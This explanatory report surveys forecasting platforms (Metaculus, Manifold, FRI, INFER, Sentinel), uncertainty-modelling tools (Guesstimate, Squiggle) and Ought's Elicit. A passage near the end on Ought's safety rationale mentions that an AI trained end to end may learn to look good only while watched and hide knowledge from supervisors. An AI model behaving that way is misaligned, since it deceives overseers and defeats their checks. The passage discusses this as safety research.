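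Suppose the question above lasts five days and resolves Yes. Alex said 80% throughout, Bailey said 60% for the first three days, and Cedar said 20% from the second day on. Their Peer scores are +96, +10 and −106. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster who shares a useful discovery helps rivals and lowers their own score.

If a Metaculus question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. People sometimes complain that they got a small score for being right, but the rule removes the flaw that Arb's review found in IARPA's scoring, which rewarded inflated forecasts on questions that could resolve early. The first day of a ten-day Metaculus question counts for a tenth of the score whether or not the event happens that day, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating.

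In tournaments, each winner's share of the money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score. Three winners with totals of 30, 20 and 10 would receive about $3,200, $1,400 and $360 from a $5,000 prize pool. Squaring encourages people to forecast early and on every question, but it also rewards big wins disproportionately, which can tempt people to gamble. Metaculus claims only that the method is "essentially proper", meaning that honest forecasting is the best strategy, when a tournament has enough unrelated questions.

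### Manifold's play-money markets

Manifold gets its probabilities from trading. Austin Chen, James Grugett and Stephen Grugett founded the company in 2021, with early money from grants and investors. Users bet with mana, a play currency that they receive for free or buy. The founders wanted to make prediction markets so cheap and easy that people would open one on any question they cared about, including questions too small or odd for a real-money exchange. Manifold's charity program grew into Manifund, the funder and fiscal sponsor. In 2024 the company added a second currency that users could redeem for cash, but it dropped that currency in 2025 and returned to play money.

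The person who writes a question puts up some mana to start trading and usually decides the answer at the end. A YES share pays 1 mana if the answer is Yes, and a NO share pays 1 mana if it is No, so one of each is always worth 1 mana in total. An automatic market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares and will trade with anyone at any time.

In the simplest version, with no fees, the market's probability is the number of NO shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares. A pool of 100 YES and 100 NO gives 50%. Suppose someone spends 50 mana on YES. The market maker converts this into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each. It then gives the buyer YES shares until the product of the two share counts returns to its original value, 100 × 100 = 10,000. That leaves 66.7 YES shares in the pool, so the buyer gets 83.3. The new probability is 150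 / (150 + 66.7), or about 69%.

The buyer paid 0.60 mana per share on average. If they think the chance is 60%, they have spent too much, because their expected payout is 60% of 83.3, or the 50 mana they put in. They would have done better to stop when the price reached 60%, after spending about 22 mana. Someone who thinks 69% is too high can now buy NO and push the price back down. The probability settles when no one finds it worthwhile to keep trading.

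A market gives more weight to people who bet more, while the Community Prediction weights forecasters equally except for how recent their forecasts are. Betting lets someone who knows something few others do move the probability a long way. It also lets a rich, careless person do the same until someone corrects the price, which may never happen on a play-money site with thousands of small markets. Markets give people more reason to share information than Peer scores do, because a trader can buy first, publish what they know, and profit when the price moves.

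### The Forecasting Research Institute and the persuasion tournament

Tetlock is also chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a 501(c)(3) charity founded in 2022. In its launch announcement, FRI argued that the first generation of research, including Tetlock's own, had proved that accurate forecasting was possible but had not shown how to use it. FRI therefore studies which questions are worth asking and how forecasts can help with real decisions.

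Open Philanthropy was the main backer of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a single grant of $10.08 million. That is about seven times what FRI spent in 2023, which was $1.4 million according to Intellispect, a site that summarises charities' tax filings. FRI's revenue that year was $235,000, and Lucidodata's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists $3.1 million for 2024.

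The institute's best-known study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and updated their forecasts again. FRI offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Because forecasts about 2100 could not be scored soon enough to pay rewards, it also asked participants to predict what the two groups would say.

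FRI's 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, gives participants' median forecasts after months of paid argument. AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds during the debate.

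It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months, and nobody has shown that their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. The experts know the technology, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks for a living. The lack of movement over four months of discussion counts somewhat against both groups, because their estimates should have moved closer together if each side had held evidence the other lacked.

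By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, allowing a partial test of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public. The track record therefore doesn't favour either side of the argument about extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Their underestimates of AI progress are a reason to think that some of them would give higher risks today, though faster progress need not mean proportionally greater danger.

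FRI now follows expert opinion over time through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a two-year grant of $1.071 million to set up a panel to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%.

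FRI itself thinks the panel may be too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both groups also underestimated progress in the 2022 tournament, so this looks more like a consistent bias than chance. But the benchmark results don't show how far off the estimate of 2050 is, if at all, because benchmarks measure self-contained tasks, and an AI can do very well on them long before it outperforms most lawyers at everything a lawyer does.

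### INFER at RAND, and Sentinel

INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) was an attempt to bring crowd forecasts back into the American government. It grew out of Foretell, a platform at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In 2022, an intelligence research laboratory at the University of Maryland started INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs, using seed money from Open Philanthropy. INFER was meant to give officials early warning of threats, help them assess risks and guide their spending. Its organizers hoped to add classified sites later.

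RAND, a nonprofit research institute with many government clients, took over the program in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) describes an attempt to have forecasters work alongside analysts. The program chose 50 of its best forecasters to focus on topics its clients cared about, and hired six of them to work with RAND researchers and teach them the methods. This was a sensible response to the problem with the intelligence agencies' own market, which no office was responsible for introducing to analysts.

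In May 2025, RAND still hoped the RAND Forecasting Initiative would become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but the initiative has since closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, and 183,752 written rationales, or about nine for every ten forecasts. The shortage of explanations that had hurt the older market was probably not what held INFER back.

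Sentinel aims more narrowly to spot large-scale catastrophes early enough for someone to act. It began when the forecaster Nuño Sempere revived an earlier plan for an emergency response team in a cheaper, more casual form. By his account, he raised the first money from three donors through Manifund and added some of his own consulting income. Each week the team's software gathers millions of news items, and LLMs pick out the ones that may matter. Human forecasters then assess them, add probabilities and publish a brief. In a November 2025 funding appeal in *Sentinel*, Sur and Sempere (2025) proposed raising spending on forecasters from about $85,000 a year to $264,000, to pay for full-time forecasters or a larger number of them.

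The second half of the plan, an emergency response team that would try to prevent or limit the disasters the forecasters detect, is less developed. Sentinel describes the team on its website as "somewhat inactive". Until the team becomes more active, the benefit depends on what the brief's readers do with a warning.

### Have these forecasts changed decisions?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Metaculus ran a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe with the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute and the Virginia Department of Health, and passed the forecasts to officials managing the state's response. The health department was a partner from the start, so it had a reason to read the results. This is good evidence that officials used the forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts influenced their decisions, because the department might have done the same things without the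 tournament.

RAND's review of 2024 lists several projects that used the initiative's forecasts. One team studied Russian disinformation ahead of Germany's 2025 elections. Another compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts on whether China could build advanced chipmaking machines, and expected the results to help shape policy proposals. An unnamed government client asked for forecasts on economic crises and on military risks in the South China Sea. The review also reports 32,565 forecasts from people in 66 countries, but doesn't mention any decision that changed because of them. INFER's *Looking back* (2023), which covers earlier years, describes the forecasts as a unique source of information for government clients. That description concerns what INFER provided and doesn't show whether the forecasts changed clients' decisions.

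Organizations have justified a decade of forecasting work by its effect on decisions, but there is little public evidence of that effect. Influence is hard to document even when it exists, because an official would have to write down what they intended to do before seeing the forecast and then record what they did afterwards. Most have no reason to do this. Good Judgment's customers may have examples of influence that they prefer to keep private.

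Poor accuracy is probably not the main reason. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on a 2026 analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which covered about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, where an official would most want help.

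The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argued that a new government program would have to account for agencies' incentives, and that officials should present it as an addition to ordinary analysis so that analysts don't see it as a replacement. It urged an incoming US administration to have the Office of the Director of National Intelligence resume its work on crowd forecasting. It suggested that a pilot could be built by either MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, or the RAND initiative, which has since shut down.

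## Guesstimate, Squiggle and software for uncertain estimates, from 2016

Forecasting platforms mostly give the probability of a single event. A charity deciding whether to fund a program usually needs an estimate that combines several uncertain quantities, such as how many people the program will reach, how much it will cost per person and how much it will help each person. Most people put these numbers in a spreadsheet, where each cell holds one number even if they can only estimate a range.

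FlowingData's *an uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) describes two common ways of handling uncertain quantities and calls both incorrect. One is to enter the mean of each quantity as if it were exact, and the other is to multiply all the worst cases together, then all the best cases. Using means is not always wrong, since multiplying the means of independent quantities gives the mean of their product. But it hides how far the result could be from that mean, and therefore how likely the program is to go over budget. Multiplying the extremes gives too wide a range, because the worst cases rarely all happen at once.

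### How Guesstimate works

Gooen, then a web developer, released Guesstimate at the end of December 2015, about four months after quitting his job to build it. In his launch post, *Guesstimate* (2015), he argued that effective altruists rely on estimates with very uncertain inputs but rarely calculate how uncertain the results are. The existing tools were mostly expensive Excel plug-ins and statistical packages that took a long time to learn. Guesstimate was free, ran in a web browser and let people share their models online. Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016) also described a use for it in newsrooms, where reporters tend to dislike ambiguity and spreadsheets encourage false certainty.

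A Guesstimate model is a grid of cells, each with a name and a value. Typing "5 to 20" usually gives a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value is below 5 and a 5% chance that it is above 20. The user also picks the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution is symmetrical, while a lognormal one allows only positive values and has a long tail of high ones. A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely and rules out values outside it. Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains that users can also enter proportions, such as "1 of 5" or "200 of 1000". Both centre on 20%, but the first is much more uncertain.

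Formulas connect the cells, as in any spreadsheet. Guesstimate then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each input and computing the result. It repeats this 5,000 times, according to Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations*.

Suppose one cell holds the number of people a program will reach, another holds the cost per person, and a third multiplies them. The first draw might be 8 people at $250 each, for a total of $2,000. The second might be 14 people at $160, for $2,240. After 5,000 draws, the third cell holds 5,000 possible totals. Their average is the central estimate, and dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves a 90% interval. Any cell that refers to the total uses all 5,000 values, so the uncertainty carries through the whole grid.

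The simulation can only pass on uncertainty that someone has entered. In one of his first examples, Gooen rebuilt an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of how much influence a British politician has. A commenter found the final range much narrower than their intuition suggested, and noticed that some inputs were still single numbers. Gooen agreed that the range looked narrow.

### Squiggle and a worked example

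Squiggle grew out of the box where Guesstimate users type ranges. In *Squiggle Overview* (2021), Gooen describes spending several years improving that box, adding some programming features, and then deciding to turn it into a language. Code can express things that are awkward in a grid, such as a function that estimates the number of piano tuners in New York for every year in the near future.

Squiggle's *Introduction* presents the language as a tool for estimates based on intuition, not for analysing data. It lists several weaknesses. Squiggle is slow on large models and harder than Guesstimate for people who don't program. It also can't do Bayesian inference, so it can't use observed results to revise the inputs.

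The program from the Guesstimate example takes three lines in Squiggle:

```
people = 5 to 20
costPerPerson = 100 to 400
people * costPerPerson
```

According to Squiggle's *Dist*, "to" is shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at the first number and its 95th at the second. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. Both numbers must be positive. The median of "5 to 20" is √(5 × 20) = 10, which is halfway between the two numbers on a logarithmic scale. The true value is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it.

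The mean is higher than the median because the long tail of high values pulls it up. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.421, since 20 is twice the median and the 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or about 10.9. Similarly, "100 to 400" has a median of 200 and a mean of about 219.

The total's 90% interval is about $750 to $5,330, with a median of $2,000. Multiplying the inputs' endpoints gives a wider range, $500 to $8,000. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and the variance (σ²) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The total's σ is therefore √(0.421² + 0.421²) = 0.596, which is 1.414 times each input's. Each input's interval extends a factor of 2 above and below its median, so the total's interval extends a factor of 2^1.414 = 2.665,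 rather than the factor of 4 that comes from multiplying the endpoints.

The difference arises because two extremes rarely coincide. The chance that both inputs are below their 5th percentiles is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. The total can also fall below $500 in other ways, for instance if the program reaches 4 people at $120 each. But the overall chance of a total below $500 is only 1%, as is the chance of one above $8,000, so $500 to $8,000 is really a 98% interval.

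A simulation gives slightly different figures on every run. With 5,000 draws, the upper end of the interval would typically be off by about $100. QURI's *Simple Squiggle*, a small companion program, multiplies and divides lognormal distributions by formula instead. People can use it to check a model.

A charity can use the full distribution to calculate its chance of going over budget, which it couldn't do with a single number. If it has $4,000 to spend, that chance is about 12%. Using the full distribution also avoids the mistake of dividing by a mean. If the charity has exactly $1,000 to share among "5 to 20" people, dividing by the mean of 10.9 gives about $92 each, but the average share over all the possible group sizes is $109.

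These results assume the two inputs are independent. If the cost per person is high exactly when attendance is high, the extremes coincide and $500 to $8,000 is the right 90% interval. If instead the cost per person falls in exact proportion as more people join, the total is always $2,000. Squiggle can't detect such a connection, so the user has to write it into the model.

Overconfidence can cause a much larger error than multiplying the endpoints. Suppose the user's "90%" ranges contain the truth only half the time. With the same medians and the same type of curve, the real 90% interval for the total would run from about $180 to $22,000. No software can correct this without a record of how often the person's earlier ranges contained the truth.

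### Squiggle AI

QURI found that even experts often struggled with basic programming and made errors in their models. Around the start of 2025, it released Squiggle AI, in which an LLM writes the code. *Introducing Squiggle AI* describes the process.

The user types a question, such as whether $1 billion would do more good restoring Notre-Dame cathedral or buying mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. The program sends this to the LLM with about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of material on Squiggle, because LLMs rarely write valid Squiggle without help. The LLM drafts a model, and the program runs it. If the code fails, the LLM tries to fix it and the program runs it again, until it works. The user can also ask for extra rounds in which the LLM looks for suspicious results or explains the variables. The finished model usually has 100 to 200 lines, and the user can change any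 of its assumptions.

On the Notre-Dame question, the model estimated that the mosquito nets would provide 8 million years of healthy life and the cathedral 9,000. The nets would still come out ahead if either figure were wrong by a factor of ten. Other results depend more on their assumptions. Squiggle AI estimated that a ten-person nonprofit would get back about ten times what it paid for the messaging service Slack Pro, assuming that each user saved one to four hours a month. If each user saved 6 to 24 minutes, the nonprofit would roughly break even.

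At launch, a Squiggle AI run took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and cost 10 to 35 cents, which QURI usually paid. Gooen, the main user, said building a model now took him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two to three hours. About 20 people attended QURI's three workshops, and they strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing code by hand.

That suggests the tool is convenient but doesn't show that its estimates are accurate. QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. It reported that the LLM was often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and that separate runs of the same question often gave very different results. One model estimated the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, an estimate the team called clearly overconfident. Squiggle AI also couldn't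 search the web, so users had to find their own data. QURI recommended generating two to four models for each question and adjusting them heavily.

By January 2026, QURI had moved Squiggle AI to newer LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gooen had also proposed "opinion fuzzing", which involves asking several LLMs a question with varied prompts and simulated perspectives, then examining how much the answers differ. This would show users when an estimate depends heavily on which LLM they asked. But close agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because LLMs trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

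### Causal and general-purpose LLMs

Causal, a commercial modelling tool, also accepts ranges. Causal's *Values with Uncertainty* says it runs them through a Monte Carlo simulation, much as Guesstimate does. But the same range can mean different things in different programs. Lucanet's *Values With Uncertainty*, the documentation for a similar planning product, says that "5 to 20" produces a triangular distribution, in which the middle value is the most likely and values outside the range are impossible. The average total in the worked example would then be 12.5 × 250 = $3,125, compared with about $2,390 in Squiggle. Copying the model from Squiggle to Lucanet's product could therefore raise the estimate by 31% with the same inputs.

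People can also ask a general LLM to write and run a simulation in Python. When Squiggle AI came out, QURI said its earlier experiments with Claude and ChatGPT alone had not worked well enough. It acknowledged that LLMs with access to Python had more computing power, but said the results were less interactive. A commenter on the launch post questioned whether Squiggle's benefits justified maintaining a separate language, and suggested interactive notebooks with PyMC, a Python library that supports the Bayesian inference Squiggle lacks. Gooen replied that he had seen several promising tools fizzle out, that Squiggle's interface suited this kind of work, and that most of Squiggle AI would carry over to another language if needed.

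LLMs have become much better at programming since that exchange, which weakens the case for a tool that mainly helps people get working code. Squiggle's remaining advantage is that it is easier to read. To draw from "5 to 20" in ordinary Python, a programmer usually enters the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, 2.303 and 0.421, and few readers would notice if either were wrong. Python users can also use the simpler notation through *Squigglepy*, a free package that reproduces many of Squiggle's features.

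### QURI's other projects

QURI's first platform was Foretold, where people could forecast with whole distributions instead of single probabilities. According to QURI, Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in 2020 to work on it full time. Nuño Sempere, who later started Sentinel, joined as a researcher the same year. QURI also ran Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms. The engineer Slava Matyuhin joined in 2022, when QURI released an early version of Squiggle. Guesstimate, which Gooen had set up as a startup, became part of QURI in 2023.

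Squiggle Hub let people publish their models for others to inspect and copy. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes how people might build on each other's work, with one person estimating how valuable the others' estimates are and the others adjusting their work in response. At launch, users had to copy and paste code from one model to another, but QURI planned to let models import code directly.

Gooen hoped that people would eventually submit Squiggle code as forecasts. A forecaster would submit a function that predicted, say, life expectancy for any country and year, instead of a single probability, and the platform would score its predictions as the data came in. One critic pointed out that few forecasters think this way, and that someone who expects a cure for cancer around 2030 to add three years to life expectancy in rich countries can simply say so. Gooen answered that nobody can score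 such a sentence without exact numbers and a measure of uncertainty. He later lost much of his enthusiasm for the idea because he came to expect that people would ask an LLM whenever they needed a forecast.

The team's last new tool, RoastMyPost, uses LLMs to check blog posts and research documents for factual errors, fallacies, faulty arithmetic, broken links and dubious forecasts. Gooen released it in December 2025 and acknowledged in *Announcing RoastMyPost* (2025) that it raised many false alarms. It splits a document into chunks and checks each one separately, so it may miss evidence for a claim that comes later in the document. A user commenting on the announcement on LessWrong said that the tool had found two real problems in their post, but had also repeatedly flagged leaps in the introduction as unjustified when the second half justified them. Another user got a fact check that wrongly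 claimed there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimp, and found that almost none of the flags called for an edit. Readers who rely on the tool to judge an unfamiliar article often can't dismiss such mistakes as quickly as an author who knows the subject.

### Who used the tools

People used these tools to build models for purposes ranging from household planning to charity evaluation. Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a calculation of how long it takes to get ready for preschool as the site's most popular model. Gooen built Guesstimate mainly for effective altruists, but its most common use is cost estimation and forecasting in small companies. For more rigorous analysis, Guesstimate recommends rebuilding the best model in Oracle's Crystal Ball, which works inside Excel.

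Effective altruists used the tools for their own questions. Soon after the launch, one of them built a Guesstimate model of how much one additional AI safety researcher would reduce the risk of human extinction. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, links to a Squiggle model based on the cost-effectiveness analyses of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. A researcher studying zakat, the charitable giving required of Muslims, reported using Squiggle AI to improve cost-effectiveness estimates. Someone working with the startup FutureSearch used Squiggle to calculate reference answers when spreadsheets weren't adequate.

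These examples show that people outside the team found the tools useful, but not that the estimates changed where any money went. Published usage figures for Squiggle AI are small: 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times in total in the months before its announcement.

### The decision to stop building

On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would keep its main tools running but would not develop new software or do new research. He had been doing most of the work himself for the previous year. He said he was making the change partly because he felt constrained by the computing he could afford and was more concerned about short timelines, meaning the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. Google DeepMind had also offered him a job working on AI safety, and after long deliberation he decided he could expect to do more good there.

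Development and testing cost more than serving users, which was probably not the main computing problem. At the launch prices, those 168 runs of Squiggle AI would have cost less than $60. QURI had put off building a formal evaluation of Squiggle AI partly because of the cost, and for the same reason it limited how often RoastMyPost checked facts. For RoastMyPost, the team had also tested agents, which choose their own steps, and found them much more expensive for little improvement.

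Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost remain online. QURI will pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it can, but it won't make major changes. It is formally closing Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not been operating for some time. QURI no longer has any full-time employees, only a few part-time contractors. Gooen, who remains president of its board, said that QURI had enough committed funding for at least four years of basic maintenance.

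One commenter offered to take over QURI and turn it into an incubator for related projects, at a cost of roughly $1 million over two years. Gooen was willing to help but said there wasn't much to take over apart from the software. He also warned that raising the money could be hard, since QURI had struggled to raise much smaller sums and two funders' programs for this kind of work had closed. When asked, he said he had never turned the tools into a company because the market was small and he cared more about helping altruistic researchers. A few days after the announcement, he published his old drafts and notes, some from 2017, which he had organized with Claude's help.

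## Ought and its research assistant Elicit, from 2018

Ought, the nonprofit lab that later built Elicit, wanted to know whether people could check almost any difficult piece of thinking one part at a time, as readers can check the assumptions behind an estimate in a Squiggle model. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) asked whether many contributors could answer a hard question together if each handled one small piece without knowing the big picture. It called this factored cognition. If it works, people can trust an answer that none of them could have produced alone, because someone has checked every piece.

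Ought later explained the method using the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. This question splits into whether the patients knew and whether the researchers knew. Finding out whether some patients received a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks real, helps answer the first. The placebo question splits again into one question for each paragraph of the paper, which is whether that paragraph states that there was a placebo. Someone who has never read a medical paper can answer that, and so can a small language model, which can also point to the phrase it relied on. The small answers then combine into an answer to the original question.

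Splitting a question into smaller ones can fail because a mistake about one paragraph carries through to the overall answer, or because the smaller questions are badly chosen, even if each is answered correctly. For example, correctly finding that a trial used a placebo doesn't establish that it was blind, since the real drug may taste different.

Ought wanted AI to do most of this work eventually. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that AI systems could not yet reason about open-ended questions, so the lab mainly ran experiments with people. It also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split estimation questions into parts. To find the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, for example, the model should divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 split questions the same way people did only 15% of the time. Another system built on GPT-2 split factual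 questions into parts, looked up the parts on Google and answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach might be promising.

### Experiments with human judges

In Ought's first experiments, people split a task into parts, gave the parts to others and combined the results. Tasks complex enough to be interesting needed extremely large trees of subtasks. The software also had to decide which part each person should work on next, a problem that Ought (2018) wanted the question-answering system itself to handle eventually.

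In March 2019, Ought switched to having people check finished answers. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI can already give good answers, nobody needs to rebuild them from parts. Judgments about which of two answers is better can also be used to train an AI.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what an album's reviewer thought of it, but could read at most 650 characters, which was less than the whole review. Two experts who had read the full review gave different answers, one honest and the other intended to trick the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and they could lie in their replies but not about quotations from the review. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest reply, until a judge could decide without asking more questions. The gap between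 judge and experts represented the gap between people and a more capable AI.

The trees of questions still grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tricks worked only for album reviews. A careless mistake by a single judge could also let the dishonest expert win. By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that the method worked reliably.

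The last experiment was smaller and easier to measure. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments.

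Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the full argument was split among judges, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. That is 69% accuracy, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results, and the rule was unusual. A step passed if every judge gave it a probability above about 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which required roughly three quarters of the judges to give a step at least 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. The choice of rule mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely.

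Judges were especially bad at noticing missing evidence. In eight of the nine cases where a false claim got through under the ordinary rule, they overlooked that part of the claim had no support. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described "rich kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but no short quotation proved it. Ought expected rebuttals in the experts' own words and larger trees to help, but hadn't tried either. Noticing missing evidence may be a basic difficulty for factored cognition, because someone who sees only one piece can't easily tell what the others have left out.

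Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019, probably in part because the results were inconclusive. But the experiments had used people only as a substitute for AI, and language models were about to become much better at the work.

### From forecasts to papers

Elicit began in 2020 as a tool for judgmental forecasting. It helped people turn their beliefs into probability distributions, track them over time and get alerts when a forecast changed. Ought also built Ergo, a Python library for combining human forecasts with those of statistical models. Ought later explained that it gave up on both forecasting tools because the hard part of many forecasts was the research behind them, which better forecasting software didn't help with.

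In 2021 Ought turned Elicit into a tool for finding and summarizing scientific papers. By Ought's count, Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users at the start of 2022 and about 10,000 that August, by which time more than 45,000 people had tried it. Users told Ought that Elicit saved them one to two hours a week.

### A product as an argument about AI safety

In 2022 Ought presented Elicit as both a useful research assistant and an example of process supervision. Ought built it for researchers partly because they care how someone reached a conclusion, and so would want to see the steps.

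In a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum that August, Ought explained how this was supposed to make AI safer. A system trained as a whole, or end to end, on people's ratings may learn only to look good while they are watching, and the ratings wouldn't reveal this. Ought proposed combining smaller models, each with a narrow job that people could check, so that people would have reason to trust the whole system because of how it was built. Small models would also be less able to hide knowledge from their supervisors. Ought admitted it couldn't avoid end-to-end training completely, but thought even reducing it would help. It wanted the approach to work well enough that other developers would adopt it out of self-interest.

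One questioner in the thread doubted that the safety lesson would apply to more powerful systems. The questioner said the small models might have harmful aims, and asked why, if limits and human feedback could prevent this, developers couldn't use them on one large model. The questioner also worried that the combined system might pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought replied that narrower tasks make the parts easier to align, and gave the placebo question as an example. It did not rely on the argument that Elicit only gives advice, because it saw little difference between advice and action once an AI is capable enough.

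This is a good answer for checking the small questions, such as whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. It is weaker for checking whether those questions together cover the original one, which people also have to do. The people who judged the film reviews often failed at a similar task.

Elicit's later design weakens the connection further. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* reports that when its research team used Elicit in September and October 2025, Elicit ran mostly on GPT-4 and Claude models and chose the model for each task. These are large general models that other companies trained. Elicit can supervise how it combines them, but not how they reason internally. Its success therefore shows that people want AI to do research in visible steps, but is only weak evidence that anyone could build a very powerful AI out of small,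 checkable parts.

Others feared that a better research assistant would speed up AI development more than safety research, or help companies and armies that cared little about the consequences. Ought replied that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI development much, it would be just as useful for safety. It also planned to focus on safety researchers, though it admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well. But far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so a tool that helps each of them equally still adds more to capabilities in total. The company later named OpenAI among the organizations whose researchers used Elicit, though that doesn't show that Elicit sped up OpenAI's work.

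A commenter also suggested that Ought focus less on a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems. Ought answered that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to succeed commercially, and would pursue a product only as far as it supported good reasoning. In 2023 Elicit became a company with investors, which made that reassurance much weaker.

Ought also considered whether Elicit would make it easier for people to find studies that support what they already believe. It distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from those who look for it. It hoped to help the first group by making a balanced search as easy as a one-sided one, but conceded that Elicit might, for a while, help the second group slightly more than other tools did.

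### How Elicit reviews the literature

A systematic review tries to find and summarize every study on a question, following rules set in advance. According to Elicit, three to five people typically start with up to 20,000 papers and narrow them to between 30 and 100. In February 2025 the company released a workflow that takes users through the main stages of a review.

Elicit first searches for papers similar in meaning to the user's question, so it can find a study of e-cigarettes even if the question only mentions vaping. In early 2025 it picked the 500 most relevant from about 126 million papers in Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making* now gives the limit as 1,000 papers and the total as 138 million, plus 545,000 clinical trials.

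Elicit then screens the results. It suggests criteria, such as a certain age group or type of study, and the user edits them. The software scores each paper by checking its title and abstract against each criterion, giving more weight to the important ones. Papers that score above a threshold move on to the next stage. The user can see the reasons in a spreadsheet and overrule any decision.

Elicit extracts data by reading the full papers and filling in a table with a row for each paper and a column for each thing the user wants to know, such as the number of participants. As the librarians' notes on UBC Wiki describe, it shows supporting quotations alongside the data, so a user can check an answer without rereading the paper. Elicit can also write a report that cites sources for AI-generated claims.

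In 2026, Elicit adapted its workflow to PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting systematic reviews, and released an interface that lets other software run reviews automatically. In August it launched Research Agent, which gathers evidence from journals, public data and the user's own documents and turns it into reports, calculations or slides. On 30 September it released Routines, which keep earlier work up to date as new studies appear. If Research Agent chooses its own steps, as most AI agents do, its work will be harder to check than work that follows a fixed series of stages.

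### How accurate is it?

Elicit calls itself the most accurate AI product for scientific research and says it cuts the time needed for systematic reviews by up to 80%. It also says that its search beat five others on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and that Research Agent did best on Elicit's own benchmark of drug development decisions. Independent researchers have tested earlier versions of Elicit.

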